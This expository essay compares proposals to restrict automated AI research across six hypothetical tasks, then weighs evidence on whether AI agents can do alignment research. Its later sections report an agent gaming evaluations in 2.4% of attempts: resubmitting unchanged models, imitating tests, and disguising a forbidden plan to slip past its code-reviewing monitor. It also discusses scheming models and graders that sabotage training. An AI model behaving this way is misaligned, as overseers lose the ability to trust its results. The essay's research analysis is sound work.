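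Independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to use AI to analyse what the agents had done because there was so much of it, InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026). In the same article, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta and a signatory of the Global Call, says that monitoring agents now requires AI because human oversight is inadequate. If she is right, the human who approves a project increasingly relies on a summary written by another AI, and the approval is only as reliable as that summary.

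The numbers could become much worse. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a company's computers could replace if AI matched human experts at AI research without costing more to run. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks the models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens for what a person does in a working day:

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the authors allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Even at the lowest figure, 2 million, each member of a staff of 5,000 would have to approve the work of 400 researchers, which is more than anyone could read. People could still make the important decisions, such as whether to train a new model, but they would depend on AI to tell them which decisions were important.

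Uninformed approval would be especially harmful to alignment research. When a programming tool fails, the people using it usually notice. But a flawed method for making models honest might produce a model that only seems honest, and the person who approved it would have no obvious reason to look again. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors if oversight is too weak. They add that people who take less part in the research may lose the expertise they need to find problems, which is another reason to require human assistance as well as approval.

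### What signatories now say about AI building AI

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They took part in a personal capacity. According to 董静 (Dong Jing) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on X a few days later that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

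The authors speak of an intelligence explosion if AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Their model describes how the quality of AI software, *A*, grows with the amount of research labour, *E*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software also means more labour, so the authors assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

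If λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, values based on earlier estimates from three fields of AI research, each doubling of software quality takes only about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

This leaves less and less time for anyone who has to approve new systems. By the same arithmetic, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks. A careful month-long review would be reasonable at the beginning, but by the end it would be the main obstacle to progress, just when companies had the most to gain from skipping it.

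The calculation is uncertain. In two of the three fields, the range of plausible estimates includes values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains that researchers credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make the acceleration stronger.

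The model assumes full automation, which the Beijing condition would prevent if "assistance" meant that humans had to do real work. Chan and colleagues consider whether tasks that are hard for AI could slow an intelligence explosion, and conclude from indirect evidence that fast enough automation could overcome this obstacle. Unlike a technical obstacle, a legal requirement for human work would remain even as AI improved. Requiring only human approval would slow an intelligence explosion much less.

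The paper does not cite the Beijing red line or propose that rule. It proposes that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research and develop ways to slow it down. Companies would have to report how they oversee the AI systems that do research and how they use them in high-stakes decisions. These reports could help a regulator detect rubber-stamping, since they would show whether people ever rejected or changed what the AI proposed. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies.

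The paper distinguishes safety research from capability research when it discusses support. The authors suggest that governments could prioritize alignment and safety through tax incentives, prizes or access to computing power, and they say that AI could accelerate safety research. But their proposed restrictions apply to automated AI research in general, with no exemption for safety. They even cite AI systems that beat human experts on a safety research problem as evidence that AI is getting better at AI research as a whole.

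The effect on alignment work would depend on which of these restrictions a government chose. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Under it, a safety team could use as many agents as it liked, provided its models did not become more capable too quickly. An option to pause particular research projects would also let a government stop capability work while safety work continued. A limit on scaling up automated research would restrict both kinds of work. Requiring all such research to take place in networks cut off from the internet would also restrict both, though a safety team could probably still work under that requirement.

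Chan and colleagues also see a danger in giving governments the power to decide, because a badly designed rule might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. The Beijing signatories avoided this danger by not specifying who must approve, but that left the decision to people who may profit from approval.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them split on regulatory red lines, though almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI systems with advanced programming or research skills for internal use. If they are right, the public will not see the systems that matter most for the condition of human approval, and will have to rely on reports or auditors to learn whether a person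 understood and approved the systems' work.

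## Six research tasks tested against each plan

Using a model to write code for an interpretability study that people lead is the only one of the six research tasks that is legal under all four plans. The table gives a verdict on each task and the clause that decides it. "Stated" means the text explicitly settles the case, and "inferred" means the verdict depends on interpretation. The ControlAI column refers to *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI column to the draft agreement of November 2025.

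| Task | ControlAI | MIRI | Aguirre | Beijing red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A model writes code for a human-led study | Allowed (inferred): no "major role" | Allowed (inferred): Article IV limits only training | Allowed (stated): coding assistants are Tool AI | Allowed (inferred): no new system |
| B. A model labels another model's features | Unsettled: "major role", but perhaps not in "improving AIs" | Allowed (inferred): Article IV limits only training | Allowed (inferred): tiers depend on the system, not the task | Allowed (inferred): no new system |
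| C. A model writes feedback for honesty training | Forbidden (inferred): "major role" in "improving AIs" | Allowed (stated) up to 10²² FLOP, then inspectors decide up to 10²³: Articles II and IV | Allowed (inferred): tiers, within the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed (inferred) with "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| D. Agents devise, run and check alignment fixes | Forbidden (inferred): "major role" in "improving AIs" | Left to a body (inferred), except for small projects: Articles II and IV | Left to a body (inferred): tier 3 | Unsettled: "approval and assistance" |
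| E. A model proves a theorem about agents | Unsettled: perhaps not research on "improving AIs" | Allowed (inferred): Article IV limits only training | Allowed (inferred): support for AI-written proofs | Allowed (inferred): no new system |
| F. A developer trains a stronger model for alignment research | Left to a body (inferred): licensing | Forbidden (stated) above 10²⁴ FLOP: Article IV | Left to a body (inferred): tier 3, within the cap | Allowed (inferred): people do the improving |

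Only three of the 24 verdicts are stated. The others could change if a regulator or court read the same words differently.

### Code and feature labels (tasks A and B)

When a model writes code for a human-led study, people choose the question and draw the conclusions, so the model's role is probably minor under ControlAI's rule. That is less certain if a regulator measures the role by how much time the model saves. starship006 (2024), a critic of the rule, points out that programmers often ask an assistant for code they could have written themselves, because the assistant is much faster. It is unclear how much faster the work must get before the contribution becomes "major". A study that takes two weeks with an assistant and six months without one would be a hard case.

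It is harder to argue that AI plays a minor role in labelling features, because the model does nearly all of the labelling. Whether ControlAI's rule allows the task therefore depends on whether it counts as research on "improving AIs". A catalogue of features doesn't improve a model by itself, but if researchers use it to find and suppress a feature linked to deception, the labelling becomes a step in changing the model being studied. The task is probably legal as long as nobody has planned such a change, though the rule does not specify how direct the connection has to be.

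MIRI's draft raises no such question, because labelling is inference and the limits in Article IV apply only to training. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters labels 10 million features and reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each. At two operations per parameter for each token, the job takes

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

None of this counts towards MIRI's thresholds. Aguirre caps the speed of inference at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but not the total amount. The job would exceed that cap only if the laboratory finished it in less than 28 seconds.

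Feature labelling could probably continue even if inspectors made a data centre unsuitable for training. Article VII of MIRI's draft lets them restrict the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than inference, so chips with slow connections can run models but are of little use for training them. A safety team there could label features and write code, but would have to train its honest chatbot elsewhere.

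The results of an interpretability study may be more likely to be restricted than the study itself. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that researchers might find more efficient methods by studying existing language models to understand them better. Interpretability researchers seek the same kind of understanding, so they could make a finding that Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts.

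### Feedback for honesty training (task C)

Developers already use AI feedback to train other models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites Constitutional AI, a training method in which AI models evaluate other AI systems. Only one of the four verdicts depends on whether honesty training of this kind counts as improvement.

ControlAI's "forbidden" verdict holds only on the broad reading of "improving", which includes making a model more honest. The rule's purpose favours the narrow reading, so this is the least certain of the three "forbidden" verdicts.

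The other plans don't need a definition of improvement. MIRI's draft counts all training the same way, whatever the model learns. It also includes "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the list of approved techniques might have to cover any new way of having one model write feedback for another.

The Beijing red line probably covers the honest chatbot as a new system of similar ability. Developers would easily meet the requirement for human assistance, because they do the training themselves and use a model only for the feedback. They would only have to record that somebody had approved the new version. Under Aguirre's rules, the computation used to train the grader could matter near his cap, but what it grades would not.

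Clymer and colleagues give a reason to supervise such feedback even if honesty training never makes a model more capable. They warn that a misaligned grader could sabotage the training by failing to report harmful behaviour in the model it evaluates. ControlAI's rule is aimed at an intelligence explosion and the evasion of safety limits, so this warning doesn't help to interpret it. But a regulator who exempted all honesty training as harmless would overlook the danger. Under the Beijing condition, the person approving the new model could catch a bad grader by first checking a sample of the grades, but IDAIS does not require such a check.

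### Agents that repair an alignment failure (task D)

Suppose a company asks its AI agents to stop a chatbot with 70 billion parameters from flattering users. The agents invent 500 variations of a fix, train a version of the chatbot on a billion tokens for each, test all the versions and recommend the best. People then review the recommendation.

Under ControlAI's rule, the agents have a major role by any measure. The company could argue that reducing flattery does not "improve" an AI in the relevant sense, but it would struggle to show that none of the 500 experimental versions had become more capable. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign page ControlAI wrote after *A Narrow Path*, also proposes to prohibit superintelligence precursors "such as automated AI research and hacking", with no exemption for safety work. Before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it would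 not use forbidden capabilities. A company could hardly demonstrate this for agents whose whole job is AI research. Its best defence would be that precursors to superintelligence include only research that makes AI more capable.

Under Aguirre's rules, a national authority would decide. It would assess the agents, probably placing them in tier 3, and might never hear about the flattery. The team could avoid tier 3 by using a less autonomous assistant, but Keep the Future Human warns that systems with even two of the three properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage".

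The Beijing red line does not settle this case, partly because of timing. The signatories do not want a system to improve itself or create its equal "without" human approval, which most naturally means that approval comes first. In this task, people review the result only after 500 new versions exist. A company could answer that these versions are drafts and that it creates a new system only when it decides to keep one. It would still have to show that people had assisted, and people who only read a recommendation have given little assistance.

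One passage in the IDAIS Beijing statement favours the strict reading because it puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that they will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A company would presumably not meet this requirement if it could not show when a person approved the new versions or what that person contributed. But the same project would probably meet it if a manager had approved the plan in advance and researchers had designed some of the tests.

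Clymer and colleagues propose a more demanding role for people. They recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and that they not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. If a government defined approval this way, the agents could still devise and run the fixes, but people would have to redo much of the checking, which could take longer than the rest of the project.

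MIRI's draft has precise numbers, yet it does not settle this case either. Each version takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, so the whole project takes

500 × (4.2 × 10²⁰) = 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

If the 500 versions are separate training runs, the company does not have to report them. If they form one run, the project uses more than twice the compute threshold for the ban on post-training. Article II counts a large-scale search over settings as a training run, but agents that try different methods are doing something broader. The company would say that the definition does not apply, and the technical body would have to decide.

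The company could not easily avoid the question by working outside monitored facilities. The project would take about five months on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Article VII suggests that operators of monitored data centres could have to declare what their chips are doing, and that inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. The inspectors would soon see the project's 500 related runs.

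### A theorem about agents (task E)

A proof does not change any model's parameters, so rules about training do not apply to it. ControlAI's rule, which concerns whether AI plays a major role in the research, still might, because the model does nearly all the work of finding the proof. The task could still be legal, since a theorem about agents need not be research on improving AIs. For example, a theorem about the conditions under which an agent lets people switch it off describes agents in general, including ones nobody has built. But the people who ask for such a theorem probably want to use it to build safer agents, which could count as improving AIs.

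ControlAI's rule probably allows the proof. Its examples of minor and major roles concern code and parameters, and the rule would cover much of mathematics if every piece of theory that might someday help a developer counted as improving AI. But the rule doesn't say how remote the use must be to be exempt, so the question remains unsettled.

Aguirre supports AI-written proofs about programs and their properties. A general theorem about agents goes somewhat beyond that, but his tiers and caps would not stop a permitted model from proving one. The Beijing signatories list mathematical proofs among the ways to demonstrate that a system will not cross a red line. They do not say who should write the proofs, but it would be odd to read their statement as a barrier to obtaining them.

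MIRI's November draft would restrict the theorem only if it met the general test in Article VIII. The earlier treaty on the book's website is riskier for theorists, because an official could decide that the treaty's restriction on AI other than machine learning covers a general theory of agents.

The task changes if the model learns from its own proofs. Clymer and colleagues describe a loop they call recursive learning, in which models generate training data, train on it, and so get better at generating more. Their examples include AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two mathematical systems from Google DeepMind. An engineer might add such a loop simply because the model kept failing to prove the theorem.

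With that addition, the model would be training itself, which is close to ControlAI's example of a forbidden act. MIRI's definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", so the computation would now count as training. The Beijing condition would require a person to approve and assist, and Aguirre's rules would add the new training computation to the model's total. So a ban that doesn't restrict mathematics can still affect how researchers train AI to do it.

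### A stronger model for alignment research (task F)

ControlAI's condition against AIs improving AIs does not by itself stop people from training a more capable model, because their training code is not a found system and so no AI has a role in the work. The condition therefore probably allows people to build a much more powerful chatbot while forbidding an AI from grading a chatbot's honesty. Miotti and colleagues rely on other parts of their plan, mainly licences and a limit on general intelligence, to prevent people from building such a powerful chatbot, so the table lists the case as one for a regulator to decide.

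In practice the condition would affect stronger models too, because few leading developers still work without AI. At a company like Anthropic, where a model writes most of the code, a team would have to write much of its own code again before it could train a successor. The campaign page could be even stricter, because if "automated AI research" includes alignment research, a model trained to do alignment research has a forbidden capability no matter how little AI the developer used to build it.

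The answer is clearest under MIRI's draft. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new runs, although people could keep using them. A developer who wanted to build a better research assistant would need either a larger run, which Article IV forbids, or more efficient methods, which Article VIII would probably restrict. The Director-General could in theory declare the project safe and permit an exception, but that would conflict with the draft's stated aim of stopping "before the creation of AGI systems that could automate AI research".

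Aguirre would allow far larger runs, up to 200 times the computation used for gpt-oss-120B. Below that cap, a national authority would decide whether a general, autonomous, expert-level model could go ahead. No run could exceed the cap, whatever the model's purpose. An example on the Keep the Future Human website begins with the US government asking companies to halt any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

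The Beijing red line is the most permissive here because people do the improving, not an AI. On the strict reading of "able to", a model capable of retraining a copy of itself would cross the line even if it never did so, unless access controls prevented the retraining. The signatories do not set a standard for such controls.

### Whether the researcher's purpose matters

To see how much purpose matters, suppose the developers in the feedback task want to make the model better at programming instead of more honest. Aguirre's rules, the Beijing red line and MIRI's limits on computation would apply as before, but MIRI's Article VIII might restrict a new training method if it greatly increased the model's abilities. ControlAI's rule, read broadly, forbids both kinds of feedback. Only the narrow reading treats them differently, and it judges the training by its effect on the model. Under that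 reading, a team that tried to make a chatbot honest and accidentally made it better at programming would still break the rule.

None of the four plans makes the researcher's purpose the deciding factor in whether a task is allowed. MIRI's possible exceptions for "safety evaluations" come closest, but they cover an activity, testing a model, that inspectors can recognise without asking why the team is doing it.

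A proposal from IFP, an American think tank, gives more weight to the purpose of the research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes it as part of a set of 23 recommendations for dealing with automated AI research. IFP suggests that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a threshold is exceeded, companies would get incentives to move resources to new applications of AI or to research that makes further automation safer.

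Under such a scheme, agents that repair alignment failures might receive computing power taken from capability projects. The stronger model would be harder to classify, because its developer would call it safety research and a critic would call it the risky activity that the scheme was meant to slow down. A purpose test may still work better for incentives than for a ban, because a wrong decision about incentives would waste some money or computing time rather than send an engineer to court or let a prohibited system through.

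### Permission without an exemption

Fourteen of the table's 24 verdicts are "allowed", nearly all because the task falls outside what the plan bans. Feature labelling is legal under MIRI's draft because it is not training, and under the Beijing red line because it creates no new system, but neither rule was written to protect interpretability. Only the verdict on writing code under Aguirre's plan rests on a text that names the kind of help in question. He lists coding assistants as Tool AI, though he does not mention their use in alignment research.

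Permission of this kind is easily lost. If MIRI's technical body began to restrict inference because AI had become good at research, the new rule would cover coding help, feature labels and proofs all at once, and nobody would be required to consider the effect on safety work. With an express exemption, officials would at least have to decide whether to keep it.

Conditionally permitted work is, in one respect, easier to defend than work a rule doesn't mention. Under the Beijing red line, a safety team that trains a model on AI feedback must obtain approval, but it can then cite a clause that its work satisfies. The team labelling features can only point out that the clause doesn't mention feature labelling.

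### How much depends on the kind of text

The Beijing red line, the shortest text at two sentences, leaves one of the six cases unsettled, while ControlAI's much longer plan leaves two. The red line settles the easy cases because it depends on a fairly clear event, the creation of a new system. ControlAI's rule depends on whether a role is major, which is a matter of degree, and on how closely research must be connected to improving an AI.

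In their notes, Scher and colleagues give a reason for preferring numbers. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and observe that such caps prevent disputes about how to interpret words. A cap works well for a single run of honesty training but less well for the 500 versions of a chatbot, because research projects are harder to count than nuclear explosions and people can still disagree about what to count.

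The longer texts do have an advantage when their wording doesn't settle a case, because they specify who decides. Under MIRI's draft, a team whose project is hard to classify can ask the technical body, and Aguirre assigns the hard cases to a national authority. The Beijing statement calls for regulators and international institutions but doesn't make any of them responsible for interpreting "approval" or "assistance".

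### Reading short statements as law

The Beijing signatories could fairly object that reading their short statement as closely as a law may produce gaps and oddities that reveal little about what they wanted. They could add that serious treaties also leave details for later. As Scher and colleagues note, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does not set out the specifics of inspections, which each country agreed separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

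The objection is right that an unsettled cell in the table is no evidence that the scientists were careless. But they asked governments to adopt their red lines, and any government that did would have to settle these cases. They also want access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. If one country required human approval for every new model and another only for every research project, the auditor would have to decide whether both comply, and therefore whether agents may spend a week training 500 versions of a chatbot on a single approval.

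Later restatements have already changed the scope of the red line. The abstract of Clymer and colleagues' paper describes it as covering an AI that improves "itself or other AI systems", while the introduction mentions only an AI that improves itself. The wider wording would require human approval when a large model helps to train a small lie detector, but the original wording would not. Clymer and colleagues support the red line and were not looking for loopholes, whereas company lawyers would be.

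Governments also have no agreed standard to adopt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* started from the observation that there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development.

ControlAI's proposal deserves a less lenient reading, because the group wants its policies to become law soon. It has written draft bills for Britain and the United States, and it says that more than 20 British parliamentarians backed its campaign for binding regulation in under three months. Before voting to prohibit "automated AI research", parliamentarians would need to know whether the ban covers agents that train a chatbot to stop flattering people.

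## Whether AI can be relied on to do alignment research

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting the objection that AI could do most alignment research and a short pause would therefore be enough. Supporters of automation dispute most of the premises behind those reasons.

### MIRI's argument

Companies have not solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still get models to break their developers' rules with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues infer that the first AI systems with general human-level ability may not solve alignment quickly either. The inference is reasonable but far from certain, since such systems could do the work of many thousands of people, and nobody has put that much effort into alignment.

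More capable AI systems would have a better chance of solving alignment, but building them means creating the kind of system that nobody yet knows how to align. This part of the argument fails if an AI can be capable enough to solve alignment while people can still control it, and much of the dispute is about whether that is possible.

Even the early systems might be unusable. For the plan to work, they must either be aligned, and so try to help, or be misaligned but supervised well enough to do useful work anyway. Researchers in the field of AI control design safeguards for such supervision, such as a second model that checks the first one's code, and test them against models that act as saboteurs. Scher and colleagues think both possibilities look unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either. They offer no experimental evidence and refer to long debates in internet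 forums.

MIRI concedes that automating alignment research might work, but only if the companies had a detailed plan, which none had published, and were much more cautious than the AI field is today. Its case for a long halt therefore rests on uncertainty about whether AI can do the work, not on proof that it cannot. A few good experiments will not refute this case, because it depends on how sure people need to be before they stake everyone's survival on AI succeeding.

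### When MIRI would lift the halt

Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms open but suggest that governments might require:

- an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- an AI development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution.

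World leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment, the concentration of power and instability between states.

AI researchers could speed up only part of this. Even if agents solved a major alignment problem every week, a track record of several years would still take several years to build, and people would still have to agree that the methods worked. The halt would therefore outlast a technical solution. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that governments would need years to address the other problems even if alignment turned out to be easy. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders could end early.

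A long halt is also dangerous because the agreement could begin to fail. Leaders would then have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The longer alignment research takes, the more likely they are to face that choice. Someone who accepts MIRI's halt therefore has a reason to want faster alignment research during it.

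### The case for automation

OpenAI made the best-known commitment to automating alignment research. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, run many copies of it, and use the results to align much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a target of four years. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to new products.

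They responded to the worry that early systems would be weak by arguing that many researchers of ordinary ability may solve what one cannot. This doesn't address the worry about misalignment, because a thousand copies of an untrustworthy researcher would be worse than one. The team ended without building its automated researcher, so its end is not evidence against the idea, but it does give some support to MIRI's doubt that companies will be cautious enough.

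In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike at Anthropic, say that a shortage of human researchers now holds back alignment, with more promising directions than people to work on them. Their AI agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as supervisor, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. IFP reports that in what appears to be the same experiment, the agents achieved a 97% improvement in performance, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%.

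This is strong evidence against the premise that early systems will be too weak, because the task is closely related to the central problem of alignment. But a computer could score every attempt by measuring how well the strong model performed. People supervising a real superintelligence would often have no such measure, because they would not know the right answers.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that the benefits of self-improving AI will probably outweigh its dangers and that somebody will build it anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. He adds that self-improvement can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built systems that generate a wide variety of hostile prompts or have a model explore its own abilities.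 These systems find surprising failures, which developers can then correct.

An automatic search of this kind can find faults that no person would think to look for, but it cannot show that none remain. Clune does not address MIRI's worry that the searching system might be misaligned, although he has co-written articles warning that open-ended algorithms can surprise their designers. His claim that self-improving AI is inevitable assumes that a ban would fail. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he says he reached his views over more than a decade.

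Supporters of a controlled takeoff have answered MIRI more directly, in an online discussion of its draft. They want governments to slow AI development and let it continue in steps, up to the most capable systems that people can confidently control. Laboratories would then use those systems for safety research. Like MIRI, these supporters expect a bad outcome if companies carry on as they are.

One person argued that alignment research needs more capable models as well as time. Such models are better assistants and better subjects for experiments, since a weak model may lack the faults that matter in a strong one. The same person thought that a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment work, and that MIRI should consider how much an extra year is worth with and without capable AI.

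Another supporter thought people could plausibly control even moderately superhuman systems, at least in certain fields, but was not confident of it. If control failed, the fallback would be to enhance human intelligence. The supporters had also played war games of a long halt, and the halt often broke down. Their critics think that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to use. Neither side had evidence that could settle this, because nobody has yet built such a system.

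One defender of MIRI's plan thought the two camps differed only slightly. If a government's safety team needed more computing power, it could apply to the international body, and independent researchers could verify the need. This would work only if the body were willing to grant such requests, and MIRI's draft contains no instruction to prioritize alignment research.

### Mistakes by honest agents

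*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research agents with no hidden aims could still persuade people that a dangerous system was safe. MIRI's short reply leaves this problem out.

The paper describes a typical plan for automation. Developers first build agents that can run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of their own). The agents then help gather evidence that the next generation is not scheming either. Each generation takes over more of the research, until people hand all of it over. Aguirre compared this chain to a fern relying on a series of schoolchildren.

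At each step, someone has to estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. Parts of that job are easy to check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. But a researcher may also have to infer from a set of honesty tests how a more capable model would behave if it had a chance to seize power, and nobody can safely test this by giving the model that chance. If people often judge such questions wrongly, agents that learn from human approval will learn to produce convincing mistakes.

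Combining the evidence is another source of error. Suppose that three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If three tests each miss 10% of flaws and their errors are independent, a flaw has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. If the tests all miss the same flaws, that chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. Copies of one AI model have the same parameters and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. A thousand studies by such copies may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent studies.

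Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later experiments expose errors like this in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign might come when a misaligned system is already in use.

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Physicists, for example, accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether". A long halt would not by itself prevent such errors, but it would allow more time to find them. The paper, which does not call for a ban, recommends research on how to train agents for work that people cannot easily check, either by breaking the work into parts that people can check or by learning to predict when good performance on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

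### Agents that repaired known failures

Two experiments from 2026 help show how much AI's reliability in alignment research depends on whether a computer can score the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

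For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then retrained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program tested the model and shared the score with all five agents.

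The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests, which is zero if a method fails to improve on any one of them. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so agents had to correct the fault broadly to do well.

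The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents did not know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations, where an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

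For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents. The people submitted 30 ideas, about four for each fault, and could not revise them after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues say that it is not a direct comparison.

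A second test of human input was fairer. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Agents seem to gain little from an experienced researcher's advice on where to begin when there is a good way to score their results. People still did the essential work of choosing the faults and checking the tests.

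Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the plan of having one generation align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

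Chen and colleagues also found that the AI agent cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, it resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed its code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as successes came from these attempts.

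This is encouraging for AI control, because people got useful work from agents that sometimes cheated. It is weaker evidence about a capable saboteur, because the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating, the figure covers only the cheating that the monitors caught, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases.

Chen and colleagues studied faults that belong to the easier part of alignment, and chose them partly for that reason. Their title refers to "well-characterized" failures, although Anthropic's blog version has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or so rare that nobody has built a test for it. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on them would take far longer. Alignment could then fall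 behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which companies would need to know before relying on them.

### Agents that worked on open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. The original researchers, who had worked on the questions for months, then judged the agents' papers as they would any submission.

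One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8, and they had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. This surprised most of the project's members, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original researchers also found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

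Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human judges later named, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their approach. They had enough money and time left to search for longer, but they could not tell which criticisms were fatal.

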